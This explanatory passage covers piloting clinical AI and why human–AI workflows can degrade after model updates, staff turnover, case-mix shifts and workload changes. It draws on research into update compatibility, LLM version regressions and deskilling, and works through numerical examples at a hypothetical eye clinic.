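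*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a project in Britain's National Health Service that followed guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists and began in shadow mode. The results helped the team choose settings and prepare a formal safety case. The IMDRF principles also support a pilot but leave the details to the organisation.

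There is less agreement about silent runs, which Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) define in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* as tests in the intended setting that do not affect patient care or the institution's operations. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found huge variation in how researchers run these trials and what they measure, and a lack of clear guidelines. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends that, before live use, teams document how the AI handles difficult inputs, such as images badly distorted by metal.

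Organisations also have few published examples to learn from. Of the 28 reports in the nursing review, only four covered workflows with real patients or followed patients forward in time. In one of these, an AI answered patients' questions at an outpatient reception and called a nurse when it was uncertain, but it did not call one for six of the 40 answers that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. In another, an AI phoned patients before a procedure and a nurse checked every call. The researchers estimated that checking a call took a nurse 8.9 minutes, compared with the 20 minutes that nurses said the work usually took. They based their estimate on the times at which nurses signed reports and left out gaps of 40 minutes or more, so the real saving could be smaller.

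The review found no study that tested what an organisation does for patients after an AI error. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a broader review of AI in medicine, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, change or retire their AI systems in routine use. A clinic that published its rejected inputs, pauses and corrections would add to a very small body of evidence.

### Keen volunteers and rare failures

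Staff who volunteer for a pilot may use the AI better than their colleagues. Suppose ten of the clinic's 30 nurses volunteer, and the AI raises their accuracy by 8 points but would lower the accuracy of the other 20 by 1 point. The pilot will show a gain of 8 points, but the gain across the clinic would be only 2. Penda reduced this problem by assigning officers at random. A clinic can do the same if it has more staff than pilot places.

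Random assignment doesn't remove the effect of extra attention. During Penda's first study, officers had coaches, received regular scores and knew that managers were watching how they responded to alerts. Penda also had good digital records and a long-standing programme for improving quality. An organisation that buys the same software without the coaching may get results more like those of the first month. The clinic should keep measuring results after the coaching ends, and count the coaches' time as part of the cost of the AI.

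Even a large pilot is too small to rule out rare harms. Korom and colleagues found no case of the AI's advice actively causing harm in about 20,600 visits with the tool. By the rule of three, the true rate would be below about one in 7,000, but only if staff had noticed and reported every such case. Busy staff may not connect a harm with advice given days earlier, so the upper limit on the rate is probably higher. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

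No single clinic can run a pilot that large, but clinics that use the same AI can pool their reports of harm and near misses. Military aviation learned about failures in a similar way. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that the US Air Force used developmental, operational and follow-on tests, combined with extensive use, to learn how the hardware and software in its aircraft could fail.

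## Why can a workflow that passed its tests get worse later?

A pilot tests one version of an AI with one group of staff over a few months. Afterwards the supplier updates the AI, and the staff learn, forget or leave. Either kind of change can lower joint performance, even if every component still passes its own test.

### A more accurate AI and a less accurate team

People who work with an AI learn which of its answers they can trust, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that the AI is dependable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes with elderly patients, and the doctor continues to trust its predictions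 for them.

Suppose the eye clinic sees 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cataracts. The AI is wrong about everyone with cataracts and right about the other 800, so its accuracy is 80%. The nurses have learned this, so they judge the patients with cataracts themselves, getting 90% of them right, and follow the AI for everyone else. The supplier then offers one of two updates, both 85% accurate.

| | AI right, 200 patients with cataracts | AI right, 800 other patients | AI alone | Nurses and AI together |
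|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0 | 800 | 80% | 98% |
| First update | 50 | 800 | 85% | 98% |
| Second update | 150 | 700 | 85% | 88% |

With the second update, the nurses follow 100 wrong answers about patients for whom the AI used to be right. The AI's large improvement on cataracts doesn't help, because the nurses ignore its answers for patients with cataracts. If the 100 patients are all under 40 and the nurses notice this, they can start judging young patients themselves, which brings joint performance back to 97%. They then have to judge 300 patients without the AI instead of 200.

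The nurses may take a long time to notice the extra errors. At 20 patients a day, the second update causes two extra wrong decisions a day. If confirmed diagnoses take six weeks to arrive, about 60 patients will have had a wrong decision before the nurses hear of the first one.

### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility of an update as

cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right.

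The first update has a compatibility score of 1, and the second scores 700/800 = 0.875. You can't tell them apart from accuracy alone, because when accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, compatibility can be anywhere between 0.81 and 1.

The score counts every new error equally, but a new error does no harm if the user never relied on the AI for that case. Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility with a particular user, which requires only that the updated AI stay right in the cases where the old version was right and that user trusted it. A clinic could check this for its own nurses, though a supplier with thousands of users can't check it for each of them.

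In an online game that tested this idea, paid participants decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so participants could not learn the task, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong (for example, about blue squares). Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Participants could also pass the object to a perfect checker, but earned nothing for doing so. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Participants did better when the update added no new errors. When it added errors on objects for which they had learned to trust Marvin, they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate version.

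A participant who knew exactly when to trust the old Marvin earned 3.2 cents per object on average. If all the new errors fell on objects where the participant trusted Marvin, and the participant kept trusting it in the same cases, the average would drop to 0.2 cents. Participants in the game saw the result of every decision and gradually recovered.

The AI in this work is now out of date. Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility on simple prediction models trained first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, but few real updates involve 25 times as much data. They also showed that developers can train for compatibility with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. A moderate penalty reduced accuracy only a little, and a heavy one reduced it more. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which has the same aim,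 notes that an update is most likely to lose correct answers when a model has to learn new categories, as the clinic's AI would if the supplier added a second eye disease.

### Do language models lose correct answers too?

An updated model can fail tasks that its earlier version solved, even when its average accuracy rises. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. In five updates, the old versions solved 121 to 296 problems in one programming set, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. All five updates raised average accuracy across the study's tasks, by 4 to 20 percentage points.

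Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that an answer had gone wrong, such as low confidence scores from the new model. No sign worked for every task and update. They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three examples they describe, because the old version also got some cases wrong that the new one had right.

Larger commercial models show the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well a text answers a search query, and compared the grades with people's. They kept the same instructions when they changed models. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, agreement with people on one set of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. An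 organisation therefore can't rely much on a supplier's claim that a new model is better until someone tests the model with the organisation's own instructions.

When GPT-5 Mini replaced its predecessor, 28.0% of grades went from right to wrong under the first set of instructions. The paper describes this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but its accuracy figures imply a share of all grades. If so, GPT-5 Mini got wrong roughly half of the grades its predecessor got right. On the same reading, even the mildest Gemini Flash update (3.7 to 3.8) lost about one in twenty of the older version's correct grades, although overall agreement barely changed. Repeated runs of the same Gemini version gave almost identical totals, so run-to-run variation does not explain the differences between versions.

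Some of the loss probably comes from instructions written for an older model. Rewriting them might recover it, but the new instructions would also need testing. Changes outside the model matter too. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines individual queries that get worse when a developer replaces only the component that searches for documents.

### What operators can tell about an update

A clinician may not know that an AI has changed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses "update opacity" to mean a user's inability to understand how or why an update has changed an AI. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two similar patients a month apart, get different diagnoses, and have no way to tell which to believe, since the newer version of the AI is not necessarily right.

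The same can happen between places. If two clinics each retrain the same AI product on data from their own patients, a nurse who works at both may get different scores for the same photograph. Each clinic's AI could score a photograph the same way every time and pass its local test, but a patient's result would still depend on which clinic they visited.

According to research cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), users often keep trusting an AI after an update has made it worse, and just telling them that it has been updated can help restore trust after a failure. For the nurses in the example, a notice that the AI is now less accurate for patients under 40 would be much more useful than one giving the new version number. The clinic can write that more useful notice only if someone has compared the two versions on the same photographs.

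### How the order of work shapes what people learn

Even if the AI stays the same, the people working with it change. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how the current way of working can change which way works best later. This result comes from a calculation with chosen values, not an experiment with people.

The model has 25 equally common types of case. The AI always solves 20 of them and never solves the other five. At the start, the person can solve ten of the AI's 20 types and one of the five it can't. In AI-led work, the team uses the AI's answer. In attempt-first work, the person tries every case before the two answers are combined, and the model assumes that the team always keeps a right answer if either has one. The attempt costs effort worth 0.06 of a correct answer. The expected value of a case is then

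- AI-led: 0.80
- attempt-first: 0.80 + (types only the person can solve ÷ 25) − 0.06.

At the start, attempt-first work is worth 0.78, so AI-led work looks better. But people learn from the cases they try. Each time a person meets an unfamiliar type, they have a 50% chance of learning it, except that in AI-led work they learn nothing about the five types the AI gets wrong. The table shows the results after 30 cases.

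| How the person did the first 30 cases | Person's accuracy alone | Next case, AI-led | Next case, attempt-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Attempt-first | 69.5% | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Trying the 31st case before turning to the AI is worth a person's effort if they did the first 30 that way, but not if the AI led those cases, because that training leaves them with too little to add.

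Heydari repeated the calculation for 135 settings, varying the cost of effort, the speed of learning, and how much AI-led work teaches about the AI's weak types. In 23 of them, the better workflow for the next case depended on the history in this way. This reversal happens only when the cost of effort falls between the person's value after one kind of training and their value after the other, which in the main example is between 0.04 and about 0.11. Below that range, trying first is better after either history, and above it, AI-led work is better. By the same formula, nine of the 23 reversals come from the 27 settings in which AI-led work teaches nothing about the AI's weak types, and none from the 27 in which it teaches as much as trying first. Heydari warns that 23 out of 135 is not the probability of a reversal in real organisations, because it depends on which settings were included.

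In a further calculation, Heydari let both people learn until each could solve 17 of the 25 types alone, an accuracy of 68%. The person trained by AI-led work could solve only one of the AI's five weak types, while the other could solve 2.7 on average. If a clinic tested these two nurses without the AI, they would look equally good, but the second would correct far more of the AI's errors. That advantage depends on which types the AI is weak on. If an update replaced four of the five weak types with others and left the AI's accuracy at 80%, the expected advantage would disappear.

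The model leaves out forgetting, so it describes skills that people never acquire rather than skills they lose. It is also based on the assumption, not tested on people, that people learn less about the AI's errors when they follow it.

### Has anyone measured changes in skill?

There is little measured evidence. Heydari cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students used GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chat interface did better while they had the AI but worse than a control group once it was taken away. A tutoring version of the same model, with guidance informed by teachers, largely prevented this. The experiment supports the idea that how people get help affects what they learn. But the participants were students learning new material, not experienced nurses, so it doesn't show how quickly an established skill would fade.

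A professional workflow can succeed in a trial that doesn't show how it will affect people's skills over time. In the MASAI mammography trial, which Heydari also describes, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists read each examination. Screen-reading work fell by 44.3%, and the cancer detection rate was similar. These results don't show how years of such work would affect the radiologists' own skill.

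An organisation that sees checking get worse should find out whether staff have lost the ability to check or have stopped doing it. A more accurate AI weakens the incentive to check. If a check takes one minute and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a careful nurse finds an error about every ten minutes of checking. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, finding an error takes about 100 minutes. Heydari suggests planting known errors and testing people when they are motivated to find them. If nurses then catch the errors, they need time or encouragement to check. If they don't, they need practice without the AI.

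Falling skill can also make the AI look more useful. Suppose nurses' accuracy with the AI falls from 90% to 85% while their accuracy without it falls from 80% to 70%. The AI's apparent benefit has grown from 10 points to 15, although patients are getting worse decisions. A clinic that repeats its trial should therefore compare nurses' accuracy with the AI to the original results as well as to their current accuracy without it.

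### Testing over repeated sessions

A single session can't show how people adapt. *HINT* (Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Microsoft tool for testing people and AI over several sessions before release. The researchers ran eight tests and kept data from 313 participants. Each participant did two sessions of email tasks without AI and then four with it, and in some tests the AI's quality changed halfway through those four. The tool tracked accuracy, effort and how often people used the AI's suggestions.

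In one task, the AI marked emails that mentioned events. People used it less when its precision and recall dropped from 80% to 50%, but they did not use it more when both rose from 50% to 80%. One participant said, "It was wrong so often I just ignored it." In a search task, people used the AI more when it improved and less when it got worse, perhaps because anyone can see whether the right email is at the top of the list. A clinic that starts with a poor version may get little benefit from a better one, especially if nurses can't easily see that it has improved.

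Another test compared two search AIs. One put the right email either first or about tenth, while the other consistently put it about third. An average score for each AI would have favoured the inconsistent one, but people opened substantially more emails when using it and were about equally accurate with both.

The participants were paid online workers doing short sessions, so the tests could reveal changes in reliance but not the slow loss of a professional skill. The clinic would need to test the same nurses months apart, with and without the AI, to detect that loss.

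The speed of recovery matters as well as the size of the drop. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, divides each later score by the person's score before the AI changed, then averages the shortfall from 100% over time. Suppose two nurses are right 90% of the time before an update and both fall to 60% in the first week. One recovers to 75% in the second week and 90% in the third, while the other stays at 60%. Over the three weeks, the first nurse's average shortfall is 17% and the second's is 33%, although both had the same lowest score. When Liu applied the method to a chess study in which the AI's advice deteriorated, players' performance dropped sharply and then only partly recovered.

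### When to test again

Different changes call for different tests, and some need much less than a full trial.

| Event | What may no longer hold | First step |
|---|---|---|
| New AI version or new instructions to it | Nurses' knowledge of when to trust it | Run both versions on stored photographs |
| New camera or record software | The AI's accuracy on local images | Repeat the silent run |
| New staff | Results from the nurses in the trial | Test each new nurse |
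| New case mix | The average result | Recalculate it with the new shares |
| Changed workload | The best threshold and the time for checks | Recalculate the threshold, then test under the new load |
| A year without any of these | Nurses' skill without the AI | Test nurses with and without it |

A workflow can get worse as its staff change. If a fifth of the nurses leave each year, about half of those in the original trial will have left after three years. Their replacements may never have done the job without the AI, so they may know less about the cases it gets wrong.

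A workflow can get worse when its mix of cases changes. In Hatherley's example, a celebrity's illness prompts many more people to ask for a diagnosis. If the share of cases the AI handles poorly rises from 5% to 15%, and the share it handles well falls by the same amount, the average at clinic 1 in the earlier trial example falls from 88.2% to 83.0%. This assumes that nurses respond to the AI as before, but they may respond differently once they see it fail more often.

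**Workload.** A workflow can get worse when staff have less time, even if the AI and the nurses' skill stay the same. In the earlier threshold example, staff could check 300 alerts and found 80 of 100 real cases at the best setting. If staff cuts leave time for only 150 alerts, they find about 43 cases at the same setting. They find about 63 at the next stricter setting, which had been worse before the cuts.

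### The cost of frequent updates

Google released four versions of Gemini Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, in three and a half months of 2026, about one every five weeks. The full trial described earlier takes the clinic's 30 nurses a total of 150 hours. At ten updates a year, that comes to 1,500 hours, close to a full-time job. A small clinic would find it hard to follow the National Academies' call for tests with users before every update if each test were a full trial.

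Comparing versions on stored photographs costs far less and shows which answers have changed. If the new version makes no new errors on 300 photographs that the old one got right, the clinic can be fairly confident that the new version gets fewer than 1% of such photographs wrong. If there are new errors, the nurses can judge 20 photographs that mix changed and unchanged answers. At three minutes per photograph, this takes each nurse an hour, or 30 hours in all. The clinic would then run the full trial only for updates that look harmful or unclear in the short test. Online testing can be cheaper still when the task needs no expertise. Chen and colleagues paid each participant at most $8, so a test with 50 people cost up to $400 in pay.

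A clinic can also take fewer updates, if its contract lets it stay on a tested version until it has checked the next. That gives nurses longer to learn how the AI behaves, but delays any improvement. Going back to an old version can also cause problems. When Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab reversed the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 21.8% of grades went from right to wrong, compared with 6.7% for the update itself. And if nurses have spent six months learning when to trust the new version, they have to adjust again when the old one returns.
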